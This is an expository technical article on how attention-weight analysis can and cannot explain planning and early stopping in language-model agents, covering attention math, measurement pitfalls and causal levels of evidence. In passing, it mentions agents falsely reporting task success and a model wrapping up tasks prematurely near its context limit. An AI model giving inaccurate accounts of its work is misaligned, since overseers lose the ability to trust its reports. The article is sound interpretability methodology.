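# Attention analysis as evidence about planning and stopping in language-model agents

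## Attention, agents and levels of explanation

Attention analysis is the study of where a language model draws information from as it writes. Most of this work concerns transformers, neural networks that produce text one token, or small piece of text, at a time. For each token, the network computes attention weights, numbers that set how much it draws from each earlier token. Researchers can record and plot these weights, and the plots look much like a record of which text the model used. People therefore use them to explain the behavior of models and, lately, of agents, which are language models that call tools and read the results in a loop until something ends the run.

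One explanation of this kind is "the model plans a segment at a time". In *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2025) infer a claim of this type from the attention maps of a model solving mathematics problems. Another explanation is "the agent stopped because it no longer attended to the goal", which an engineer might write after finding a half-finished task and a plot in which attention to the instructions fades.

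An engineer who believes the sentence about the goal will act on it. The engineer could restate the goal late in the prompt or, with much more effort, train the model further on long tasks. Another option is to change the harness, the software around the model that supplies prompts and tools, executes calls and enforces limits. De Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, observes that when an agent reports a success that never happened, people reflexively change the prompt, although changing the harness is the more robust fix.

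Misidentifying the cause of an agent's behaviour wastes work, and even a good fix can become unnecessary when the model changes. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports in its engineering post *Scaling Managed Agents* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks early as it approached its context limit. Summarising the old turns in place did not solve this, so the engineers had the harness clear the context and start a fresh agent from a handover note. Reminding the agent of its goal would have addressed a different cause from the one the engineers had in mind. According to the post, Claude Opus 4.5 no longer showed the tendency, so the resets were unnecessary.

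### One attention step

A model cuts its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at each position the residual stream. This stream is the sum of the token's original vector and everything that earlier layers have added to it. Each layer adds to the stream twice, first through an attention block, which brings in information from other positions, and then through a small feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the newest position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

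An attention block consists of several heads that run side by side, each with its own learned matrices. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$ (most models normalise it first, a step left out here). A head computes a query for the position that is reading, and a key and a value for every position it might read from:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

The dot product of query and key, scaled by the length $d_k$ of the key vector, gives a score:

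$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

A mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, so that no token can draw on text that comes after it. The softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(s_{im})}$$

The head's output is the weighted sum of the value vectors, passed through one more matrix:

$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

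The model adds $h_i$ to the residual stream at position $i$, together with the outputs of the other heads.

If a head at the newest token gives scores of 2, 1 and 0 to a goal token, a tool-result token and the newest token itself, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If another tool-result token with a score of 2 is added to the context, the goal token's weight drops to 0.40 even though its score is unchanged, because the weights in a row always sum to 1. A goal token that the mask leaves visible always has some weight, because the exponential never reaches zero. "No longer attended to the goal" can therefore only mean that the weight fell, or fell below some threshold, and whoever makes the claim has to say which.

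In these formulas, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine which positions a head attends to, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what information it takes from them. Elhage and colleagues stress that these are separable, so an attention weight measures how much a head draws from a position without showing what information it takes. A head's full table of weights is its attention pattern, and a model with 32 layers of 32 heads produces 1,024 such tables for a single text. Anyone who writes that "the model attended to" something has already used some metric to select or average some of them.

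### The agent loop

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines an agent as a system that wraps one or more such calls with external interaction. It assigns many decisions to the harness, including what input the model gets, which tools it may call and when execution may stop. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) describes a loop in which the agent gets a prompt, calls the model, carries out the action the model returns, takes in the result and repeats the cycle.

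Aghzal, Geva and colleagues formalize the cycle in *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*. At step $t$ the agent has a new observation $x_t$ and a history $h_t = u(h_{t-1}, x_t)$. (This $h_t$ is not the head output above.) It chooses an action $a_t = \pi(h_t, x_t)$, and the environment changes to $E_{t+1} = f_{env}(E_t, a_t)$, which yields the next observation. The language model's choice and the attention weights that bear on it are both inside $\pi$. What the harness does to the history and how a website or test suite responds can affect the attention weights only through the text that comes back.

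Anthropic's documentation includes an example in which a coding agent repairs a failing program. In its first turn, the model calls a tool that runs the tests, and three fail. It then reads two files. In the third turn, it edits one of them and runs the tests again, and they all pass. In the last turn, it reports this result, and the loop ends because the reply contains no tool call. Explaining why an agent of this design stops therefore means explaining a choice among next tokens, made at a position that an analyst can find in the log.

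Harnesses also edit what the model reads. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes one that checks the size of the context after each tool result and compacts it if it exceeds a threshold. After compaction, the goal may remain only as a paraphrase, or conceivably not at all. An investigation of why attention to the goal fell should therefore start with the exact text the model received in that turn.

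### Dividing the text into segments

Both example claims require deciding which tokens make up "the goal" and where one "segment" ends. The harness already supplies one set of boundaries, because it assembles the context from labelled instructions, tool definitions, model replies and tool results. Within a reply, an analyst can divide the text by sentence, reasoning step or tool call. Aghzal and colleagues use smaller units, labelling the parts of a single web-browsing command, such as the type of action, the expression that selects a page element and the text to enter there.

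Li and colleagues study phrasal chunks, such as "by the way". They define a chunk by its attention pattern, in which certain heads attend mostly to nearby tokens inside the chunk and look further back at its start. This definition is usable, but an analyst who places boundaries wherever attention jumps cannot then use those jumps as evidence that attention changes at boundaries. To test that claim, the analyst must take the boundaries from another source, such as punctuation or a human annotator, before looking at the attention weights.

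The claim that a model "plans a segment at a time" could mean that it prepares its next three words or its next four tool calls, depending on what counts as a segment. Evidence for either meaning gives little support to the other.

### Planning, early stopping and forced exit

A model plans when it forms information about later output before writing it and uses that information to shape what it writes. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". A model that plans might settle on "rabbit" before starting the second line and steer every word towards it. A model could also produce the same line without such a target, finding a rhyme only when it reaches the last word, which they call improvisation.

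Their criterion for planning has two parts. An internal feature at an earlier position must encode the later word, and suppressing that feature must change the next token, change at least one token on the way and remove the later word from the output. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, use a separate term for each part. A "planning-compatible" representation is one from which a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations, can decode the later word. A "causally active planning site" is a place where swapping in the activation from a run with a different rhyme shifts the output towards that rhyme. Aghzal and colleagues use "planning" more loosely, for whatever computations drive an agent's choice of actions over a whole run, so a finding about couplets may not apply to planning in their sense.

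Early stopping means the model itself ends its reasoning or its run before the task is done. A reasoning model writes out its thinking, then produces a special end-of-think token to close the thinking and begin its answer. In a forced exit, an outside method or limit ends the reasoning or the run, whatever the model would have done.

A run that the model ended and a run that a limit cut off can leave the same half-written file, so researchers need the log to distinguish them. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists the labels that come with every reply from its models. One label marks a reply that the model completed by itself, and others mark a reply that reached the length limit or filled the context window. A refusal is best put in its own category, since separate safety classifiers can issue it. For whole runs, Anthropic documents a second record, which shows whether the run hit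 a cap on turns or spending. When a run hits the turn cap, the label on its last reply may show that the model was requesting another tool. In that case the model had not decided to stop, so an attention plot of that reply cannot show how it made such a decision.

Even when an agent does stop early, the cause may be unrelated to the goal. Anthropic warns in its list of stop reasons that a model sometimes returns an empty reply, labelled as complete, when a developer inserts text straight after each tool result. The history then shows a user message after every result, and the model ends its turn to fit that pattern. This can happen while the goal is still in the context, and the fix is to change how the harness formats messages. Establishing that the agent stopped before the task was done also requires an outside check, such as a test suite, because an agent's own report of success may be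 false.

### Four levels of claim

"The agent stopped because it no longer attended to the goal" can be read as at least four kinds of claim: a description, a prediction, a causal effect or a mechanism. Each requires more evidence than the one before. This order draws heavily on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation, whose rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies the ladder to research on the internal workings of models. Evidence from a lower rung is not enough to support a claim on a higher one. Description and prediction both belong to the lowest rung, association.

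As a description, the sentence means that in these runs, these heads gave the goal tokens less weight in the final turn than in earlier turns. It does not explain why the run ended. Repeating the measurement and finding no fall would refute it, as would finding that the analyst had marked the wrong tokens as the goal. If the sentence is about the model in general, a new set of runs without the fall would also refute it.

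The predictive claim is that low attention weight on the goal helps forecast whether the model is about to stop, in runs that were not used to set up the rule. Formally, $P(\text{stop} \mid w) \neq P(\text{stop})$, where $w$ is the weight on the goal. To be useful, the forecast should also beat a simple baseline such as the number of turns so far, since the weight may fall and stops may become more frequent just because runs get long. Failing on new runs, or doing no better than the turn count, refutes the claim. A forecast that passes both tests can be used to warn that an agent is about to stop, but it doesn't show whether raising the weight would keep the agent working.

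The word "because" belongs to the next level. A causal claim says that changing the weight, with the rest of the computation left to run as usual, changes how often the model stops:

$$P(\text{stop} \mid do(w := w')) \neq P(\text{stop})$$

The *do* marks an intervention, such as adding a number to the attention scores of the goal tokens. If the model stops just as often after the weight has changed substantially, the claim fails for the conditions tested. A change in the stopping rate does not fully confirm the claim, because weights sum to 1 and a boost to the goal takes weight away from everything else. The model may carry on only because it now gives less weight to a discouraging error message. If an equal boost to irrelevant text had the same effect, it would expose this problem. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*,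 want authors to write down such assumptions, test at least one, and say how the conclusion changes if it fails. They write that "Validation is not identification", meaning that a measured effect does not by itself show that the proposed cause is the right one.

If cutting attention to the goal made a model stop, that would show that losing this attention is sufficient for stopping, but most stops in ordinary use could still have other causes. Joshi and colleagues treat the step from sufficient to necessary as a separate inference that needs its own evidence. A claim about one particular run, such as that the agent would have continued if the attention weight had been higher, is a counterfactual. It has to specify what stays fixed, which for an agent includes the tool results and the random draws used to sample each token.

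A mechanistic explanation describes how an effect comes about. *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000), a standard reference in the philosophy of science, defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes". In a scheme A→B→C, the explanation lies in the arrows, so an arrow that nobody can describe in detail is a gap in the explanation. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to neural networks and adds that it is useful in practice, because someone who knows which parts produce a behaviour, and by what activity, knows where to change it.

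A mechanistic explanation of a language model's behavior must include what the model reads, where it reads it, how it transforms that information, and how the result changes the output. For example, an invented mechanism for stopping could start at the first token of a reply, where two heads in a middle layer read an unmet requirement from the task description. Later feed-forward layers turn the heads' output into a signal that work remains, which lowers the probability of a closing message and raises that of a tool call. When the heads' weight on the requirement drops, the signal weakens and the model writes the closing message.

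Each link can fail separately. The heads may carry information about formatting but not about the requirement, or the signal may stay the same when the requirement changes. Blocking the route from heads to signal may leave the stopping rate unchanged. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines the field as seeking explanations that can be refuted and that concern only the neural network itself. Under that restriction, even a complete mechanism explains only why the model favoured a closing message given the text in its context. Explaining how that text came about requires studying the harness and the environment.

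## Measuring attention over an agent's run

The software that serves agents does not normally keep attention weights, so researchers have to recover them afterwards. They save the run, pass its text through the same model again while recording the attention weights, choose layers and heads, label the segments, and aggregate the weights into a few numbers. The choices made at each step can create an apparent effect or hide a real one.

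### Recovering the weights

The saved record has to contain the exact tokens the model received in each turn, including tool definitions and the markers between messages. If the harness only appended text, one forward pass over the final context covers every turn, because the causal mask stops later tokens from changing the attention patterns of earlier ones. If the harness compacted or deleted anything, each version of the context needs its own pass.

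The second pass is necessary because fast attention code computes each head's output without storing the attention weights. Li and colleagues generate a response with fast code, then run the prompt and response together through a copy of the model that stores the weights. In their training runs, the second pass took 1.6 seconds of a 72-second step for sequences of 1,024 tokens, and 10 seconds of a 300-second step for 8,192 tokens. *Looking Is Not Picking* (Chen, 2026) uses the same method for models choosing among tools, with the slower "eager" mode of the Hugging Face transformers library. Analysts can check the second pass by comparing its token probabilities with those logged during the run. A large difference suggests that they have the wrong text or the wrong model version.

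Storage is a bigger problem than time. For a run of 10,000 tokens, each head's table has 100 million entries, so 1,024 heads need about 200 gigabytes at two bytes per entry. Analysts therefore keep only part of the data. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) takes 25 saved runs per task domain, picks out sentences in which the agent reasons about what to do, averages the weights over each sentence's tokens, and keeps the 128 highest-weighted positions for every head. This discards the smaller weights, and in a long context thousands of them can add up to a large share of the attention.

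These methods don't work for closed models, whose developers return text but no attention weights. Passing a closed model's transcript through an open model would show only how the open model attends to that text. Some open models also lack a full set of attention patterns. Qwen3-Next, a hybrid model from Alibaba, has standard attention only in every fourth layer. Its other layers use Gated DeltaNet, which carries forward a compressed summary of the past and exposes no standard attention weights. For those layers, *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* reconstructs which earlier tokens contributed most. An analyst who skips that reconstruction covers only a quarter of the layers and should say so. When the software exposes a standard layer's queries and keys but not its attention weights, the analyst can recompute the softmax, as Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues (2026)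 did for simulated driving agents in *Reward-Conditioned Attention*.

Researchers have not agreed on which layers and heads to measure. Chen averages over all of them. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) averages all heads of the final layer and reports a similar trend in its main measure at other layers. Li and colleagues, when they use attention to guide training, take five layers from the middle third of the network and separate the heads into groups. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) scores each head separately.

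Labelling segments is mostly routine, but searching for text can match the wrong segment. Chen finds each tool definition by searching for its text and converting character positions to token positions. In a long run, the same string may also appear in the user's request or an earlier call, so it is safer to take labels from the harness's record. Wan and colleagues label segments by role (system prompt, user messages, earlier replies and current reply) and treat the first three tokens separately.

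### How far back the weight goes

The simplest measure is mean look-back distance. For head $h$ and the set $R$ of positions in the response,

$$d^{h} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R}\sum_{j \le i} A^{h}_{ij}\,(i-j)$$

Li and colleagues rank heads by mean attention distance, and suggest calling the lowest 30% local and the highest 30% global. This measure depends heavily on the length of the text. At position $i$, a head that spreads its weight evenly over all $i$ tokens has a mean distance of $(i-1)/2$, so its score grows through the run even though its behaviour stays the same.

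The distance measure is also sensitive to attention sinks. A head's weights must sum to 1 even when nothing in the context matches its query, and trained models often put the leftover weight on a fixed position, usually the first token, which contributes little content. At position 2,001, a weight of 0.1 on the first token adds 200 tokens to the distance, so a head that mostly uses the sink will rank as global without retrieving anything.

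Windowed average attention distance, or WAAD, is a measure for local heads. Li and colleagues average the weights of those heads and cap every distance at a window $W$, which they set to 10:

$$\mathrm{WAAD}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \bar A^{\,loc}_{ij}\,\min(i-j,\,W)$$

Suppose that at one position the averaged weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, on tokens at distances 1, 2 and 40. The cap reduces the distance of 40 to 10, so WAAD is $0.6 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 10 = 2.2$. At another position the weights at these distances are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, which gives $0.4 + 0.4 + 4.0 = 4.8$. The second position appears as a peak on a plot. Li and colleagues interpret such peaks as the model using earlier context to prepare a new phrase.

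But if the token at distance 40 is a sink, this "planning" peak doesn't reflect retrieval. Leaving the sink out and rescaling the other weights to sum to 1 gives weights of 0.67 and 0.33 at both positions. WAAD is then 1.33 at both, so the peak disappears. If the distant token were a quantity from the problem statement, there would be no reason to leave it out, and the peak would remain. An analyst should report the weight on sinks separately, as Chen does for the first token, and recompute WAAD without them. Tokens at other positions can also be sinks. One sign of a sink is that it draws similar weight from almost every row, whatever the text there is about.

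Because of the cap, a token 40 back and one 4,000 back both count as 10, so WAAD can show that attention moved beyond nearby tokens but not where it went. The window size also matters. When Li and colleagues used WAAD to decide which tokens to emphasise in training, the resulting model averaged 38.6 on five mathematics benchmarks with a window of 10, 37.2 with a window of 5, and 37.0 with a window of 20, compared with 37.1 without any such signal. These scores measure usefulness for training, so they don't establish that 10 is the right window for describing a model's attention.

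For training, Li and colleagues select tokens by the size of the change in WAAD from one token to the next, $|\mathrm{WAAD}_i - \mathrm{WAAD}_{i+1}|$. If three consecutive tokens have WAAD values of 2.2, 4.8 and 2.2, the peak and the token before it both score 2.6, so the rule does not distinguish the start of a phrase from the end of the previous one.

### How much later text returns to a token

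Future attention influence, or FAI, works in the other direction. It is the average weight that a token receives from later positions, measured over the global heads:

$$\mathrm{FAI}_j = \frac{1}{|T(j)|}\sum_{i \in T(j)} \bar A^{\,glob}_{ij}, \qquad T(j) = \{\, i \in R : j + H_{lo} \le i \le \min(N,\, j + H_{hi}) \,\}$$

The last position in the text is $N$. In training, Li and colleagues count later positions from 10 to 100 tokens away. When they analyze attention patterns, they count all positions from the token to the end of the response.

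The term $\min(N, j+H_{hi})$ shortens the window near the end of a response, which can raise the scores of late tokens. If every token receives a weight of 0.02 from positions 10 to 20 tokens later and 0.002 from positions 21 to 100 tokens later, a token in the middle of a long response has an FAI of $(11 \times 0.02 + 80 \times 0.002)/91 \approx 0.004$. For a token with only 15 positions after it, FAI averages only the weights from distances 10 to 15, so it is 0.02. This is almost five times as high, although both tokens receive the same weights at the distances they share. FAI is undefined for the last ten tokens because their windows are empty.

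Li and colleagues report that high-FAI tokens become denser as a response approaches its final answer, and attribute this to the need to consolidate earlier reasoning. That may be right, but a shrinking window would produce the same trend. If the window runs to the end of the response, it gets shorter with every token, not only over the last hundred. Scoring only tokens that have a complete window, or comparing tokens followed by the same amount of text, would control for this.

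Bogdan and colleagues measure attention received by whole sentences. For each head they first average the weights over all pairs of tokens in two sentences, which gives a table $M_{ab}$ of the mean weight from sentence $a$ to sentence $b$. They then average each column over later sentences at least four away:

$$r_b = \operatorname{mean}_{a \ge b+4} M_{ab}$$

A head in which a few sentences have far higher $r_b$ than the rest is a "receiver head". They identify such heads by kurtosis, a statistic for how heavy the tails of a distribution are. With $n$ sentences and mean $\bar r$,

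$$K = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_b (r_b - \bar r)^4}{\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_b (r_b - \bar r)^2\right)^2}$$

The kurtosis $K$ is computed for each reasoning trace and then averaged over traces. Its fourth power makes it very sensitive to single outliers. If one sentence in 100 receives a high score and the others share a low one, $K$ is 98. If ten sentences receive the high score, $K$ falls to about 8, although a head that returns to ten key sentences could well be more interesting. Multiplying all the weights by a constant leaves $K$ unchanged, so a head that gives sentences very little weight can still rank at the top. An attention sink inside the first sentence could also produce the outlier, so it is worth recomputing $K$ without that sentence.

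### How much a segment receives

For questions about goals, tools and tool results, the natural measure is attention mass, the total weight on a labelled segment. Chen averages it over the $H$ heads of a layer and over a chosen set $Q$ of reading positions:

$$m(S) = \frac{1}{H\,|Q|}\sum_{h}\sum_{i \in Q}\sum_{j \in S} A^{h}_{ij}$$

A segment's total attention is a sum over its tokens, so long segments get more of it. Benabdelouahad and colleagues give an example from outside language. Their driving agents read 280 tokens at each moment, of which 200 describe the road and 10 describe the planned route. In one agent, over three test scenarios, the road received 63.2% of the attention and the route 7.1%. The road's total was about nine times the route's, but the route received more than twice as much attention per token.

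However, dividing a segment's total attention by its length can overcorrect. If a head attends to a 300-token tool definition mainly through one token at its end, the per-token average will be tiny even though the definition supplied everything the head used. It is safer to report both the total and the per-token average, along with the share the segment would get if attention were spread evenly.

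That even share is especially useful when a context grows. A 50-token goal makes up 5% of a 1,000-token context and 0.25% of a 20,000-token one, so its attention mass will tend to fall during a run whether or not it drops below the even share. Wan and colleagues find that as the context grows, the system prompt's share of attention declines, the share of the model's own earlier replies rises, and the share of user messages stays fairly stable. User messages accumulate too, so an effect of length alone would presumably raise their share as well, but the relative lengths of user messages and replies would still need checking.

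*IACM-RL* (2026) compares a tool-using model that reads its full dialogue history with another that reads a short summary of the current state. The first spreads its attention thinly over the history, and the paper gives this "dilution" as the cause of repeated tool calls and of losing track of what the user wants. The second puts much more weight on the goal, but its attention is also divided among far fewer tokens, so input length may explain some of the difference. Padding the summary with irrelevant text to the length of the full history would show how much of the difference remains.

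For choices between tools, Chen uses a margin, which is the mass on the correct or "gold" tool's definition minus the average mass on the incorrect tools, or distractors:

$$\text{margin} = m(\text{gold}) - \overline{m(\text{distractors})}$$

The margin, which is the gold tool's attention minus the distractors' average, removes anything that adds the same amount to every definition. It does not remove the effect of an attention sink, which scales down all the other weights by the same factor. Suppose the gold tool has a mass of 0.08, the distractors average 0.04, and the sink's share then rises from 0.2 to 0.6. The other weights halve, so the margin drops from 0.04 to 0.02, while the ratio of the gold tool's mass to the distractors' average stays at 2. The margin also depends on where the gold tool's definition appears in the prompt. Chen measured an average margin of 0.045 with the gold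 tool first, 0.027 with it in the middle and 0.041 with it last, while success rates hardly changed. The order of the tools should therefore vary across trials, with each tool appearing equally often in each position.

### How concentrated the weights are

Attention entropy measures how widely a row's weight is spread. Xu, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, use it in robot-control models to decide how many planned movements to carry out before looking at the scene again. They take the weights on $N$ image and language tokens, rescale them to sum to 1, and compute

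$$E = -\sum_{j=1}^{N} p_j \ln p_j$$

Attention entropy is 0 when all the weight is on one token and $\ln N$ when the weight is spread evenly over $N$ tokens. This maximum is 6.9 for 1,000 tokens and 9.9 for 20,000, so entropy tends to rise through an agent's run simply because there is more text. Dividing by $\ln N$ puts entropies from contexts of different lengths on the same scale, from 0 to 1.

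Attention sinks lower a head's entropy. With 1,000 tokens, a head that puts half its weight on a sink and spreads the rest evenly has an entropy of 4.1, which looks fairly focused. Rescaling the weights over a subset of tokens avoids this but hides how much weight the subset had. A head could give the goal 1% of its attention, spread that evenly over the goal's tokens, and still have the maximum entropy. Averaging across heads can also raise entropy. Two heads that each attend to a single, different token both have an entropy of 0, but their averaged pattern has an entropy of 0.69.

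### Position, punctuation and the choice of heads

Recent text tends to receive more attention than older text. In an agent's last turn, the newest tool result will often receive more attention than a goal stated 30 turns earlier, whether or not the agent is still pursuing that goal. A fair comparison is between the goal and other text at a similar distance, such as an unrelated line in the same system prompt. Researchers can also reorder the segments and measure again, provided the text still makes sense.

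A sentence's position in the run separately affects its score, as Bogdan and colleagues explain in an appendix. Later sentences share attention with more sentences, which lowers their scores. They are also closer, on average, to the sentences that follow them, which raises their scores. There is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel, and leaving out the nearest sentences reduces only the second. In exploratory checks, Bogdan and colleagues found no sign that position invalidated their results, but they still list it as a confound.

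Removing the effect of position statistically is a more direct control. Xu and colleagues found that entropy was correlated with errors in the robot's predicted movements, but later movements have both higher entropy and larger errors. After they regressed both quantities on the movement's place in the sequence, a correlation of 0.214 remained. An agent study could regress out turn number and context length in the same way.

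Pooling several runs can also distort a correlation, because runs differ in their typical levels of attention. In the driving study, the correlation between collision risk and attention to other vehicles was 0.088 when the researchers pooled every moment from 50 scenarios. It was 0.291 when they computed it within each scenario and then averaged. The second figure uses only the 31 scenarios in which risk varied substantially, so part of the increase may come from that selection. Computing correlations within runs does not remove trends that attention and stopping share as a run gets longer.

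Punctuation draws attention for reasons that may have little to do with a segment's content. Li and colleagues observe that commas, full stops and line breaks attract high weights across many layers and heads, perhaps because they mark boundaries. Tool calls and results are full of brackets, quotation marks and line breaks, so a structured tool result could receive more attention than a plain-language goal just because of its punctuation. Computing each measure with and without these tokens will show whether this happens. For claims about boundaries, it is better to compare punctuation at a segment's edge with the same marks inside it.

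Averaging attention over heads that behave differently can hide a change. If one head's weight on the goal falls from 0.6 to 0.2 while another's rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the average stays at 0.4. In the training experiments of Li and colleagues, the average benchmark score was 39.2 with signals from selected local and global heads, 36.5 with signals averaged over all heads, and 37.1 without attention signals. Attention patterns also differ between layers. FAI peaks fell on or just after WAAD peaks 60% more often than chance in the top third of the network, but only 26% more often in the middle third.

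Such differences can lead researchers to search many heads and keep those that show the expected pattern. Among 1,024 heads with no real relation to stopping, about 51 would pass a test at the 5% level by chance. Choosing heads by a fixed rule on one set of runs and testing them on another guards against this. Bogdan and colleagues did part of this when they computed kurtosis separately on two halves of their problems. The heads' scores correlated at 0.67, which shows that the ranking is fairly stable. They kept 16 heads for their main comparison of sentence types but 64 for a second model, where they say the larger number gave more pronounced differences. The top sentence types were the same either way, but the size of the differences depends on a choice made after seeing the results.

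Selecting runs has the same effect as selecting heads. Benabdelouahad and colleagues report that attention to other vehicles rose by 77% under high risk in the 16 scenarios where the correlation between risk and attention exceeded 0.3. Because they selected the scenarios for that correlation, some rise was bound to appear.

### Weights before a decision and weights on its tokens

The row at position $i$ belongs to a token already in the text, and the model uses it to predict token $i+1$. The last weights that can affect the choice of a tool are therefore in the row just before the tool's name. In the name's own row and all later rows, the model is already conditioning on that choice.

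Li and colleagues describe a WAAD peak at the start of a phrase as the retrieval that produces the phrase's first token. But their formula for position $i$ includes the token at $i$, so the weights in row $i$ can only influence later tokens. The peak would have to come one row earlier to support their description.

Chen compared both kinds of measurement by how well the margin separated successful from failed tool choices. He scored each by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher margin than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is chance. On synthetic tasks, weights on the answer tokens reached 0.751 and weights at the last prompt token reached 0.603. On tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool use, the figures were 0.893 and 0.787. The earlier weights contained some information about the outcome, but noticeably less than the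 later ones.

One reason for the gap could be copying. A model that is writing a tool's name attends to that name in the prompt, which shows which tool it chose but not why. Chen tested this by leaving out the name's tokens, both where the model wrote them and where the prompt defined them, and the AUROC fell only from 0.893 to 0.877, so literal copying accounts for little of the result. However, the remaining output tokens still come after the choice. A model that has named a weather tool will attend to that tool's definition to fill in the arguments, so high attention weight on the definition may be a consequence of the selection.

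If an agent reasons before acting, even the row before the tool call may come after the decision. If its reasoning already includes a sentence such as "I should run the tests", the row to examine comes before that sentence. The same applies to early stopping. Once an agent has started a closing message that reports passing tests, it will probably attend to the test results, whatever led it to stop. The weights that could have influenced the decision to stop are in the rows before the closing message, or before any earlier statement that the agent is finished.

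## Why an attention pattern does not show what the model used

Moving $W_O$ inside the sum in the formula for a head's output gives one vector for each token the head reads:

$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, f_j, \qquad f_j = W_O v_j$$

An attention plot shows the weights $A_{ij}$ but not $f_j$, the value vector in the form that reaches the residual stream. A token with a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.09. A token with a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 5 contributes one of length 0.5, more than five times as long, but looks unimportant on the plot.

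*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) measured attention weights and the lengths of the vectors they multiply, $f_j$, in BERT, an early transformer, on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Within a head, the length of $f_j$ typically varied by about 22% around its average, so for most words the weight was a fair guide to the contribution. The separator token that BERT places after each paragraph was an exception. It received large weights, but its vector tended to be shorter when its weight was larger (rank correlation −0.69), so it contributed little to a head's output. For commas and full stops, the correlation was weaker, at −0.25. Rarer words also had longer vectors, although the weights were almost unrelated to word frequency. If the models behind agents work similarly, large weights on the brackets and line breaks of a tool result may hardly affect a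 head's output.

### From the head to the next token

Even the size of a position's contribution does not show which text the information came from, because after the first layer each position's vector also contains information from other positions. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) traced this mixing in BERT with gradients, which measure how much a small change in an input would change a later vector. In deeper layers, a smaller share of each vector came from the token at its own position, though that token usually remained the largest single contributor.

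The causal mask lets information move only forwards, so a token in a tool result can hold information about a goal stated near the start of the context. Suppose a head in layer 5 copies an unmet requirement from the task description to the line break that ends the latest tool result. A head in layer 20 can then read the requirement from that line break while giving the task description almost no weight. An analyst who looked only at layer 20 would wrongly conclude that the model was no longer using the goal.

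Information can also bypass the head under study. The residual stream carries each token's own content to later layers, feed-forward layers transform it, and other heads may supply the same fact.

A head's contribution may also have little or no effect on the output. The residual stream is a sum, and a later layer can add a vector that cancels some or all of what the head added. If a head raises the score of a tool call by 2.0 and a later layer lowers it by 1.9, the net effect is 0.1, however striking the head's attention pattern. Later layers may also be insensitive to the direction the head writes in, in which case its contribution stays in the stream without affecting the next token.

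### The dispute over attention as explanation

In 2019 researchers argued about whether attention explains a model's predictions. They mostly studied recurrent networks, an older kind of model that reads a text word by word and updates a running state. In these models, typically LSTMs, an attention layer took a weighted average of the states, and a final layer turned the average into a label, such as "positive review". Researchers often highlighted the words with the most weight and presented them as the reasons for the label.

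Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explained a model's output, they should agree with other measures of each word's importance. They compared the weights with gradients and with the change in output when they deleted each word. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. For film reviews, tau was 0.37 with gradients and about 0.3 with deletion. On the task of telling baseball posts from hockey posts, it was only about 0.1 with either measure.

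They also expected different weights to produce different predictions. To test this, they shuffled the weights of each text 100 times and recorded the median change in output. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. For one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the altered weights highlighted "was", but the prediction was the same. Shuffling that review's weights changed the prediction by a median of 0.006. However, shuffling changed the prediction considerably when the model detected diabetes in hospital notes, where a few words almost determine the answer.

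Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set the largest attention weight to zero, rescaled the rest, and compared the result with removing a randomly chosen weight. In their main recurrent models, neither removal changed the predicted label in 84.2% to 89.6% of cases, depending on the dataset. They also removed items in ranked order until the label changed. In every model whose encoder mixed information between words, ranking by gradient needed fewer removals than ranking by attention weight at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. They concluded that attention "noisily predicts" importance.

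An unchanged label is weak evidence that the model ignored a sentence, because a reviewer who dislikes a film usually says so more than once. Serrano and Smith raise this point themselves. Their comparison with gradients is harder to dismiss, because they tested both rankings on the same redundant texts.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but objected to the altered weights. A trained model computes its weights from the text, but Jain and Wallace had replaced them by hand, separately for each example, with weights that no trained model had produced. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention could provide one explanation even if others existed.

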